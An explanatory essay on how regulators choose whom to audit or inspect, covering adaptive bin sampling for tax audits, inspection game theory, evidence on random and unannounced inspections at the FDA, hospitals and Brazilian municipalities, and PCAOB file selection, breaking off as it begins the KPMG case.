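2. A formula converts the predictions into risk values without changing their order. One version is 1/(1 + exp(−α(r − κ))), where r is the prediction for a return and κ is the prediction at the cut-off the agency would use if it simply took the highest. The agency sets α. A value near zero makes all returns almost equally likely to be picked, and a high value concentrates the audits on the riskiest.
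3. The method sorts returns with similar risk values into bins.
4. It draws a bin by lot, with a probability proportional to the bin's average risk value, and then draws a return from that bin with equal chances for all. It repeats this until the budget runs out. The agency can also reserve some audits for the very highest predictions.
5. After the audits, it divides each result by the probability that the return would be selected, and uses the adjusted results to estimate the average for everyone.

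The last step, Horvitz–Thompson estimation, divides what each audit found by the return's chance of selection. If a risky return had a one-in-two chance and the audit found $10,000, that counts as $20,000, because the return represents itself and one similar return that wasn't drawn. If a safe-looking return had a one-in-100 chance and the audit found $300, that counts as $30,000. This weighting removes the bias towards risky returns, but it can let a single audit change the estimate a lot. If the audit of that safe-looking return had found $50,000, it would count as $5 million. The method can therefore guarantee each bin a minimum chance of selection, which limits the weight of any one result.

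Henderson and colleagues tested the method on NRP audits for tax years 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. They treated these returns as the whole population and had each method select 600 a year from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information from each return. Results arrived with a delay, as they do in reality, so the selections for 2008 could draw only on audits of 2006 returns. In the first two years, all methods selected at random because no results were available yet. The researchers ran the test 20 times on different subsets of the data.

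| How the method picks 600 returns a year | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
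| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The spread is the standard deviation across the 20 runs. Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and its revenue was within the margin of error of the other targeted methods. It therefore removed the bias with little or no loss of revenue. Methods that found more money also tended to audit people with higher incomes.

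The table's results are less favourable to the new method if the aim is simply to be close to the truth. Counting both bias and spread, its steadier version was off by about 25 per cent in a typical run. Auditing the returns with the highest predictions plus a few random ones, and letting the model estimate the rest, was off by only about 10 per cent. Henderson and colleagues still consider model estimates unacceptable for many public purposes because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. This is a fair objection, because an agency can calculate the spread and reduce it by auditing more returns, but more audits may not reduce a model's bias, and the agency can't measure that bias without a random sample. The researchers could measure it in this test only because all their data came from random audits.

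### A worked example with 1,000 firms

The same trade-off appears in a small inspection programme. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and a risk score flags 200 of them. Of the flagged firms, 20 per cent have a control failure, as do 5 per cent of the other 800. The score is good, since a flagged firm is four times as likely to have a control failure. Yet each group contains 40 firms with failures, so half of these firms are ones the score did not flag.

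The agency can inspect 50 firms a year. For simplicity, assume that an inspection always finds a failure if there is one, and that the failure rates stay the same.

| How the agency picks 50 firms | Failures found per year, on average | Chance of finding an unflagged failure in one year | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the flagged group | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 flagged, 10 drawn from the unflagged | 8.5 | 40% | 87% |
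| All at random from the 1,000 | 4 | 87% | Over 99% |

Each year, the mixed programme finds on average 40 × 0.20 = 8 failures among flagged firms and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 among the others. That is 1.5 fewer than the agency would find by inspecting only flagged firms. The chance of finding at least one failure among the unflagged firms is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, in one year and 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 per cent, over four years.

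Ten random inspections a year can show that the score misses failures, but they are too few to estimate accurately how many. After four years, the agency would expect to have found two failures in 40 unflagged firms. That result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.6 to 17 per cent. Even if the agency found none, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent.

A small random share of inspections is better at detecting that a score has stopped working. If the failure rate among unflagged firms rose to 15 per cent, ten random inspections of those firms in a year would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. An agency that inspected only flagged firms would see no change in its results. The PCAOB has a similar check because it inspects some randomly chosen audits as well as the ones it suspects.

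### The odds that deter

So far the failure rates have been fixed, as if firms did not respond to the inspector. Game theorists have studied how those being inspected respond since the 1960s, when the US government commissioned studies on verifying arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, which models an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules and would try to hide it.

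The simplest case is a passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket. If cheating gains b and being caught costs F, a cheat who faces a detection probability p can expect to gain b − pF. Cheating stops paying when

p ≥ b/F

If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20 to cancel the expected gain from not paying. If passengers who are caught must also pay the fare, the threshold falls slightly, to b/(b + F), where b is the fare and F is the fine.

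For a factory, p is the chance that inspectors come multiplied by the chance that they find the problem. The FDA carries out about one inspection a year for every five sites, and in the earlier example of 20 batch records, inspectors had a 64 per cent chance of finding the problem. Multiplying the two gives about 13 per cent a year, so being caught would have to cost the factory roughly eight times what it gained by cheating.

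If an agency inspects only firms above a fixed cut-off, p is zero for every firm below it, and no penalty can deter them. Random inspections raise p above zero, but only slightly in the worked example. Ten inspections among 800 firms give each a 1.25 per cent chance, so the penalty would have to be 80 times the gain. For flagged firms in the same programme, five times the gain is enough. A firm that can't tell whether it has been flagged will assume the overall chance of 5 per cent, so a penalty of 20 times the gain would deter it. Keeping the scores secret therefore helps, as long as firms can't guess them. The economist Edward Lazear has modelled the possibility that concentrating inspections may work better when there are too few to deter anyone if spread evenly.

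The threshold also shows that random selection need not give everyone equal odds, because firms that gain more from cheating need a higher chance of inspection to keep them honest. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) cites work on arms control in which inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable. Adaptive bin sampling could do this too, because it gives riskier returns higher odds of selection without reducing anyone's to zero.

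Avenhaus compared the ticket model with public transport in Munich. The rate of checks there roughly matched the threshold, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to the model, fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets, and that inspectors did not allow enough for differences in when and how often people travelled. Both problems would have made the checks less random.

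Auditees can also exploit patterns over time. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period while the auditee counts them. Suppose there is one visit for two half-years, and a firm that gets caught loses as much as it would have gained by getting away with it. If the inspector always comes in the first half, the firm cheats in the second. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector comes in the first half with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. The second half is more likely because an early visit leaves the firm free to cheat for the rest of the year.

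The firm can then expect the same small gain whichever half it picks. If it cheats in the first half, it succeeds two times in three and gets caught one time in three, for an average gain of one third of the prize. If it waits, it can cheat safely only when the visit has already happened, which is one time in three, so its average gain is again one third of the prize.

In von Stengel's model, the inspector does even better by announcing these odds and credibly committing to them, because the auditee then complies while any visits remain. Inspectors can therefore publish the lottery's odds as long as they keep the result secret. But after the last visit, nothing deters the auditee. The FDA's ranking has a similar weakness, because a factory drops down the list just after an inspection.

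### What happens after an inspection

These models assume that auditees know the odds and respond rationally, but real auditees may not. Random inspections help test how they behave. Ordinary inspections often follow an accident or a complaint, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so a before-and-after comparison makes the inspection look more effective than it was.

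Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* by using data from California, where the workplace-safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

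Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injury claims cost 26 per cent less. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no harm to employment, payroll, sales or credit ratings. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others.

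The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn the firms from and had to find matching firms themselves, and because inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

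A later paper by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), studied a federal programme that had also allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 per cent. Using these data, the researchers calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. The random inspections thus provided evidence for selecting fewer workplaces at random, though the agency would still need to select some that way to tell when its targeting had gone out of date.

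The evidence from tax audits is more mixed. Beer and colleagues examined about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Over 3,000 of them had their 2014 return audited face toface, and almost 14,000 had it audited by post. The IRS had selected most of the audited taxpayers for their risk, so the researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble them on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score.

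When a face-to-face audit began before the taxpayer had filed the next return, reported tax rose by an average of 42 per cent over the following two years, compared with similar unaudited taxpayers. After a later face-to-face audit, it rose by 21 per cent. Late postal audits raised reported tax by 26 per cent in the first year, but after early postal audits it fell by 3 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second. The researchers could not explain the fall. A letter may make the IRS look less capable than people had feared. In one survey, most people who had been audited by post said they had never been audited.

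Laboratory experiments have found that audits can also backfire through the "bomb-crater effect", in which people report less income after an audit because they believe another is unlikely so soon. This belief is wrong if the agency makes an independent random draw every year, but an agency that leaves people alone after an audit makes it true. Beer and colleagues also mention earlier research in which audits that found nothing made people report less afterwards. This is a particular problem for random selection, because many of its audits find nothing. In Henderson and colleagues' test, more than half of the randomly chosen returns needed no change.

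### What happens to everyone else

Most of the deterrent value of inspections should come from their effect on people who aren't inspected, since there are so many more of them. That effect is harder to measure, because without an audit nobody knows whether these people are cheating. The NRP gets around this problem by auditing a random sample, which shows how honest each type of taxpayer is in a given year.

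The share of individual returns that the IRS audits fell from about 1 per cent in 2008 to 0.5 per cent in 2014. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, an IRS working paper by Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), compares the errors in NRP returns for 2006 to 2015 with the audit rate that the same type of taxpayer had faced three years earlier. It uses this lag because audits take years to start and finish, and most people learn about them from acquaintances or tax advisers.

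Where audit rates had fallen, people hid more income. A drop of one percentage point in the audit rate was associated with about $450 more hidden income per return from sources such as partnerships and capital gains, which other parties report to the IRS only in part. The increase was about $390 for income that hardly anyone else reports, such as a sole trader's earnings, but only $36 for wages, which employers report in full. With the same drop, overclaimed deductions and overclaimed credits each fell by about $95 per return. The researchers suspect that when audits become more common, some people stop hiding income and pad their deductions instead.

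One study estimates that each dollar the IRS spends on audits brings in $3 directly and another $5 to $20 by changing the behaviour of people it does not audit. The wide range is warranted because the study relies on changes over time and does not fully separate the effect of audit rates from that of other things that changed in the same years, including a deep recession. The study also concerns the overall audit rate, and most of those audits were not random.

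Brazil provides better evidence on a lottery. In 2003 the federal government began selecting municipalities at public draws held with the national lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Most towns with up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible, and by February 2015 the programme had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Auditors have little say in what they examine. The head office also picks the projects at random, such as building a school or buying medicine, and sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. If they see signs of corruption outside these projects, they have to ask the head office for a new order. After the audit, the agency publishes the report online.

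*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) draws on later rounds of the lottery, when some municipalities were selected again. It compares these with municipalities being audited for the first time. Because the lottery determined which municipalities had been audited before, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in the previously audited group. The study found no sign that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, but ordinary mismanagement did not improve.

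Each additional audit of a neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in municipalities with local media. An audit did not change anyone's chance of being drawn next time, but mayors did not know how many more lotteries the government would hold, and seeing an audit nearby apparently made the risk feel more real. Fear of legal punishment seems to have mattered more than fear of losing an election. A past audit made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely, and in the researchers' model, legal costs account for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. A lottery without prosecutors behind it would probably have reduced corruption much less, consistent with the threshold b/F.

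Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the odds of an audit were announced, much as in von Stengel's model. In May 2009 the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, drawn at random, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

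### The burden on firms that did nothing wrong

A random draw often selects people who have complied with every rule, and they have to find documents, answer questions and perhaps pay an adviser, which can be a serious burden for a small firm. Texas McCombs' *Audits Can Bring Bad News or Benefits to Small Businesses* summarises research by Andrew Belnap and colleagues on 2,508 corporations with up to 500 employees that the IRS had audited at random.

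Firms that had underpaid their tax were 2.7 to 12.6 percentage points less likely to survive if they were audited, depending on the measure. On average, audited firms that had complied were about as likely to survive as firms the IRS had not audited. But compliant firms that had a long audit were 1.6 to 6.0 points less likely to survive. Long audits also reduced later revenue, though not wages, employment or investment. Some firms benefited, because the audit led them to hire a new tax preparer or adopt a more efficient tax structure.

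The IRS chose the firms at random, but not the length of their audits. A firm with chaotic books may take longer to audit and also be more likely to fail, so the audit may not have caused all of the difference. An agency could still first check what it already knows about each firm, as the NRP's designers intended, and limit the time examiners spend on firms with no sign of trouble. But a short audit finds less, and a random audit is meant to find problems that nobody suspected.

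## Arriving without notice

A random draw leaves firms unsure whether inspectors will come. But if inspectors then write to the chosen firm to set a date, it can prepare before they arrive. Drug regulation shows how firms use that time, because the FDA has long inspected most American plants unannounced while giving foreign plants weeks of notice.

In January 2014 the FDA planned to visit a plant in northern India on a Monday. The plant belonged to Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker that had pleaded guilty the year before to felonies over falsified data. Eban (2019), a journalist who spent a decade investigating the generic drug business, reports that the official in charge feared the date had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday morning. Two investigators went straight to the laboratory and found dozens of workers preparing for Monday's visit by backdating training forms, test results and cleaning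 records that staff should have filled in as they did the work. A notebook on one desk listed the papers they still had to forge. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs from the US market.

### What a factory can do with notice

In 2019 GAO interviewed 18 FDA investigators who worked abroad. Fourteen saw drawbacks in announcing inspections, mainly because a plant can use the time to clean up and update or write procedures. Some of this preparation is real improvement, if it lasts, but some is fraud. Altaf Lal, who ran the FDA's India office from 2013, told headquarters about internal memos ordering employees to create false records before an inspection.

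Hospital managers who know the date of an assessment have subtler methods than forging documents. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists several: putting the most compliant staff on shift, befriending the assessors, distracting them from weak spots and arranging the timetable so that the tour misses the worst areas.

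One FDA investigator told Eban that factories can change even their buildings quickly: "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." Other things are harder to change in a few weeks. Electronic systems often record when someone created, altered or deleted an entry, and investigators told GAO that they could still find serious problems from these records at an announced inspection. A factory also can't recall every vial it has sold without drawing attention, and it doesn't control its suppliers' records.

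A factory that falsifies its official figures may also need the true ones to run production, and inspectors can find those on any visit. In October and November 2013, shortly before the FDA cut its notice period in India, investigators inspected a Marck Biosciences plant in Kheda. According to RAPS, a professional society that publishes regulatory news, they found unofficial records of visual checks that often showed many more defects than the official batch records. The company's quality unit had reviewed only the official set. More notice might have given Marck time to remove the unofficial records, but as at Wockhardt, investigators who read only the official ones would have missed the deception whenever they visited.

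### Twelve weeks abroad, none at home

In 2019 FDA officials estimated that foreign plants got about 12 weeks' notice from US-based investigators. Investigators in the FDA's China office gave five working days for routine inspections and none for those prompted by a specific concern. Their colleagues in India usually gave three to five days but could call half an hour ahead. But US-based investigators took part in 90 per cent of inspections in India and 75 per cent of those in China in fiscal 2018. Nobody knew exactly how often the FDA arrived unannounced abroad, because its database had no field for this until June 2020.

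By then the agency had already tried short-notice inspections and dropped them. From January 2014 it gave Indian plants one business day's notice or less, starting with the Ranbaxy visit. Lal had proposed the change partly because the factories were arranging the investigators' travel, including golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. Eban writes that the FDA ended the programme in 2015 without explanation, at a time of political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. The agency told GAO that it ended the programme because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating it, and because it needed to analyse the data and the effects on its resources and on industry. It kept one part of the programme, which was to make travel arrangements without involving the factories.

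Congress later told the FDA to try unannounced inspections again, and provided $3.5 million in its 2021 budget for pilots in India and China. Before these could start, the pandemic led the agency to announce every inspection in advance for safety reasons, including those in the United States, from July 2020. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reported in April 2022 that the new pilot had begun in India in March, but that Covid restrictions had delayed the start in China.

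In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad and end what its commissioner, Martin Makary, called a "double standard". Eglovitch and Mezher (2025) noted in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* that the agency did not say how many inspections it planned or in which countries. The FDA had reportedly paused the pilot a month earlier, after laying off many of the staff who arranged investigators' travel.

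Two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, have since published figures for the two foreign offices in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| FDA office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced (approx.) | Announced (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 | 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | 66 | 10 |
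| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 | 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | 70 | 44 |

The percentages make the change in India look larger than it was. With part of the year still left, the India office had made about as many unannounced visits as in the whole of 2025, and their share rose mainly because announced visits almost disappeared. In China the number of unannounced visits nearly doubled. By the autumn, both countries had received more unannounced visits than the year before, according to an FDA official cited in RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. The table covers only the two offices' own inspections, not those by investigators who fly in from the United States.

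### Do unannounced inspections find more?

Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's worst grade rose by almost 60 per cent under the first India programme. This is the most striking figure in favour of surprise inspections, but she does not say how the agency chose the plants, and that choice alone could produce such a rise.

Suppose that 10 per cent of routine inspections end in the worst grade, compared with 30 per cent of inspections that follow a complaint or an earlier violation. If the second kind grows from 10 to 46 per cent of all inspections, the share ending in the worst grade rises by 60 per cent, from 12 to 19.2 per cent, even if inspectors give as much notice as before.

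During the pandemic, the share of FDA inspections that ended in the worst grade rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA was announcing all its inspections in 2021, so surprise can't explain the increase. The share probably rose because the FDA had postponed most routine visits and was concentrating on plants it already had reason to worry about.

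It is unknown whether the mix of plants changed as much in India in 2014. FDA inspections there rose from 114 in fiscal 2014 to 204 in fiscal 2015, so investigators were certainly reaching plants they would not have reached before. Ranbaxy's guilty plea had also given them reason to look harder for falsified data. Nobody can say how much of the rise in problems found came from surprise, but some of it probably did, since what the investigators saw that Sunday would have been out of sight by Monday.

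Comparing foreign plants with American ones doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show what inspectors would have found at the same foreign plants without notice. In its 2025 announcement, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. That statement covered food and medical devices as well as drugs. For drug plants alone, GAO found a much smaller gap between 2012 and 2018, with deficiencies of any kind in 64 per cent of foreign inspections and 59 per cent of domestic ones. Both comparisons do show that announced inspections can find many deficiencies.

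The pilot that began in 2022 should give a better answer, because the FDA designed it to compare the two kinds of visit. The agency plans about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. Even that may be too few, because if 13 per cent of announced visits end in the worst grade and surprise raises that rate by 60 per cent, to about 21 per cent, a comparison of this size has only about a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

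The pilot has progressed slowly. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 pilot inspections, only 32 of them announced. In January 2025 it was still evaluating interim results, according to the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing. By March 2026 it had completed about 62 per cent of the planned visits, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026). The expansion may make the pilot harder to finish, because if the FDA wants nearly all its visits to be unannounced, it will have few announced ones to compare them with.

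Danish researchers ran a randomised trial of unannounced inspections in 23 public hospitals (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*). They told every hospital the date of a meeting at which assessors would report their findings, and let all of them believe that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. This was true for 11 hospitals. At the other 12, assessors arrived about three months early. Pairs of assessors, also assigned at random, rated each hospital on 113 indicators.

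Hospitals fell short on 4.0 per cent of ratings at the unannounced visits and 3.5 per cent at the announced ones. After statistical adjustment the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is only limited evidence against surprise visits. The margin of error allows for a gap of up to 2.5 points, which on a base of 3.5 per cent would mean about 70 per cent more failures. More importantly, the hospitals had been promised that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect their accreditation, so managers who expected a visit had no formal reason to prepare for it. If they didn't prepare, a surprise visit would find the same conditions as an announced one. A drug plant that could lose access to the American market has a much stronger reason to prepare.

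By contrast, an earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if assessors came at short notice. Australia has required short-notice assessments of all its hospitals since July 2023. Scanlan and colleagues, who are now studying the effects at two hospitals in Queensland, say there is still little evidence on how well the method works.

### When the plant knows what inspectors will look at

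The FDA publishes the programme its investigators follow, so a manager knows the six systems they choose from and what they should check in each. In the quality system, for example, investigators look at complaints, rejected batches and the firm's own investigations of failures. In the laboratory, they check whether analysts calibrate their instruments and follow the written test methods.

The visit also follows a familiar course. Ivy Sweeney, an FDA inspection official, told a conference in March 2026 that investigators usually come during normal operating hours, ask for the most senior person on site and hand over a notice of inspection. They then look at the production floor, review procedures and records, and discuss their findings with the firm at the end of each day. Those meetings let the firm correct misunderstandings, but they also give it a good idea of where the investigators will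 go next.

Unannounced inspections still help when their content is this predictable, because they make keeping up appearances more expensive. Suppose a plant is inspected once every five years, or 260 weeks, and each week of keeping up appearances costs the same. With 12 weeks' notice and a one-week visit, the plant pays for 13 weeks. Without notice, it has to pay for all 260, which costs 20 times as much, so following the rules may be cheaper. Lal made the same point about the law: "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month."

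Arriving without notice works less well when the deception takes little effort to maintain. Eban writes that at one Indian plant, the paperwork for sterility tests was in perfect order and appeared to show that air, water and surfaces were free of microbes, but the samples did not exist. A plant like that is ready for an inspection on any day, so investigators have to ask to see the actual samples.

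The timing also has to be hard to guess. A manager who knows how the FDA's Site Selection Model treats the time since the last inspection can tell roughly when a visit is due. If investigators nearly always come during office hours, a plant can leave its worst practices to the night shift. Sweeney said visits had become less predictable because the agency no longer manages to inspect plants every two years, but fewer visits also weaken deterrence.

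### Behaviour changes once the inspectors are inside

Even when the date of an inspection is kept secret, staff know about it once the inspectors arrive. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, sends teams without warning every 18 to 36 months. They watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and write up notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a 2017 study in which Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague at Harvard asked whether patients fare differently while the inspectors are there.

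The study used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. For each hospital, it compared patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The two groups should have been alike because the hospital did not choose the date, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

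Of the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the roughly 1.46 million admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the true number could be from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 per cent in the surrounding weeks to 5.93 per cent in inspection weeks. As a check, the researchers assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, and the drop was bigger with the real dates than in 99.5 per cent of the random assignments.

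It is unclear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in hospital infections or in most other safety measures that inspectors care about. Hospitals also admitted as many patients as usual and kept them as long. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching, and Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. The effect disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

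This improvement was real for the patients, but it means that an inspector who watches people work sees them at their best, even when nobody expected the visit. Surprise preserves evidence from before the inspectors arrived, such as the records, the samples and the state of the machines. An inspector who wants to know how a production line normally runs should therefore spend less time watching operators and more time examining that evidence. The study may understate the effect, because hospitals know roughly when an inspection is due and some may already have been more careful than usual in the comparison weeks.

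### A surprise that comes every year

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its custody rule for American investment advisers in 2009, after Bernard Madoff turned out to have invented the trades in his clients' accounts. Under that version of the rule, an adviser that holds clients' money or securities, or has the power to withdraw them, must generally hire an independent accountant to make an unannounced check once a year that the assets exist. The accountant picks the date, which must vary from year to year. The accountant usually compares the adviser's books with confirmations from the bank or broker holding the assets and from a sample of clients, and must tell the SEC within one business day of finding a material discrepancy.

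The surprise is useful because an adviser who has taken clients' money might otherwise borrow enough to replace it for a day. But the adviser chooses and pays the accountant, who starts from the adviser's own list of clients and may miss an account that isn't on it. The examination establishes whether assets exist but reveals little about whether the adviser invests them honestly or well. Many private funds can avoid the examination by sending investors audited accounts every year.

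As in von Stengel's model, an adviser who has just had the year's examination knows that the next is probably months away. SEC examiners reported in 2013 that some accountants carried out their "surprise" examinations at the same time each year, which made them even easier to predict.

### What surprise costs

FDA officials told GAO that they announced foreign inspections to avoid wasted trips, to get the factory's help with travel and to keep investigators safe. The pilot has shown that these concerns are real. For safety, the FDA decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit, but between 2012 and 2018 it sent only one on 77 per cent of foreign inspections. If visits last as long as before, the same staff can make only about half as many.

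Some trips fail. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they were not ready for an inspection. Both times, the FDA sent the investigators to a different plant the next day, which is easier for an agency that already has people in the country and other plants on its list. Twice, investigators found a foreign regulator already inspecting the site, but this caused no difficulty.

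A plant can also be open but not doing the work an inspector needs to see. If it makes a certain injection during only two weeks of the year, a visit on a random date will almost certainly miss it. The person who runs a critical test may be on holiday. The FDA still announces some inspections in the United States so that the right records and staff are available.

Visas and distance make surprise much harder abroad. Investigators based in the United States may need several months to obtain visas and arrange travel. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) noted that unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for an escort in restricted economic zones had also deterred the agency in the past. In China, a new visa process and laws on espionage and national security slowed the pilot. Staff who live in the country they inspect can move faster, but in June 2024 four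 of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant.

Every travel booking can also reveal a planned inspection. Eban describes hotels that passed on investigators' itineraries and executives at rival firms who warned each other in a WhatsApp group. Some leaks came from the FDA's own India office, so the official running the 2014 programme arranged travel through the US embassy, and for the Ranbaxy visit he booked flights outside the agency's system. A leak is worse than an open announcement in one respect, because the inspectors believe they are seeing an ordinary day and may trust a clean result more than they should.

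Unannounced visits also burden the auditee, but perhaps less than announced ones. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, observe that politicians and regulators often expect unannounced inspections to reduce the burden on those inspected. An organisation that doesn't know the date can't spend months rehearsing for the visit. In the Danish trial, the assessors saw no sign that unannounced visits were more inconvenient, and staff reacted well to them.

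### How short is short enough?

The FDA's pilot counts a visit as unannounced if the plant learns of it no more than 72 hours ahead, and some plants get less than an hour. Notice is short enough only if the plant can't hide the problem inspectors are looking for before they arrive. Seventy-two hours is therefore too long for anything on paper. Shredding paper takes only hours, as the truck outside the Intas plant showed, and the Ranbaxy staff evidently thought a weekend was enough to backdate their forms.

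Short notice still lets inspectors catch problems that take weeks to fix, such as a contaminated water system or a workforce that has never learned the procedures. Australian hospitals may get about 48 hours' notice. A manager can't retrain a ward's staff in that time but can probably still change who is on shift.

Longer notice is reasonable when inspectors mainly need people to explain something. Three of the investigators GAO interviewed saw benefits in announcing some visits, such as those made before the FDA approves a drug, because the plant can gather the documents and staff the investigators need. But pre-approval inspections also check whether the data in the application are authentic, and notice gives a dishonest applicant time to alter them.

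An agency that has to give notice can reduce the opportunity to hide problems by securing the records first. Since 2012 the FDA has had the power to request drug makers' records without visiting. If it asked for a copy of the laboratory's electronic data in the message announcing the inspection, the plant could still paint the walls before the inspectors arrived, but anyone who altered a test result would risk a mismatch with the copy.

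## When auditors can predict which files will be opened

Audit firms have to lock their records before the PCAOB's inspectors read them. A firm keeps the evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts in a file, and in 2016 the rules gave it 45 days after issuing the opinion to complete that file. Once the file is locked, knowing the inspection date is of little use, because the firm can no longer change what the inspectors will read. But it is very useful for a firm to learn, before it locks its files, which ones the inspectors will choose.

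### How the PCAOB chooses

The auditee here is the audit firm, and inspectors select from its finished audits of listed companies. According to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed 64 of the firm's audits in that inspection. They chose 48 by risk and drew 12 at random. A "target team" picked the other four to study current topics, such as work that audit firms send to service centres abroad. In some years, the PCAOB reviews as few as 2 per cent of the audits done by the firms it inspects annually, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025).

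Inspectors then read only parts of each file. They mostly pick areas that are complex, large or likely to contain errors, and areas where auditors have repeatedly made mistakes, though they may add others to be less predictable. They also interview the people who did the audit. If they think they have found a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and send a written comment. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report it.

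The most serious findings about individual audits appear in Part I.A of the inspection report. A Part I.A deficiency means that the firm issued its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published.

The PCAOB gives the firm no say in the selection, since the firm could otherwise steer inspectors towards its best files. It also keeps its detailed selection method confidential and does not reveal which audits it has chosen until it notifies the firm.

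### How KPMG got the list

KPMG had a strong motive to find out which of its audits inspectors would examine. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 34 per cent of the KPMG audits they reviewed in 2012 and in 23 of 50, or 46 per cent, in 2013. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what the firm did next, which it later admitted.

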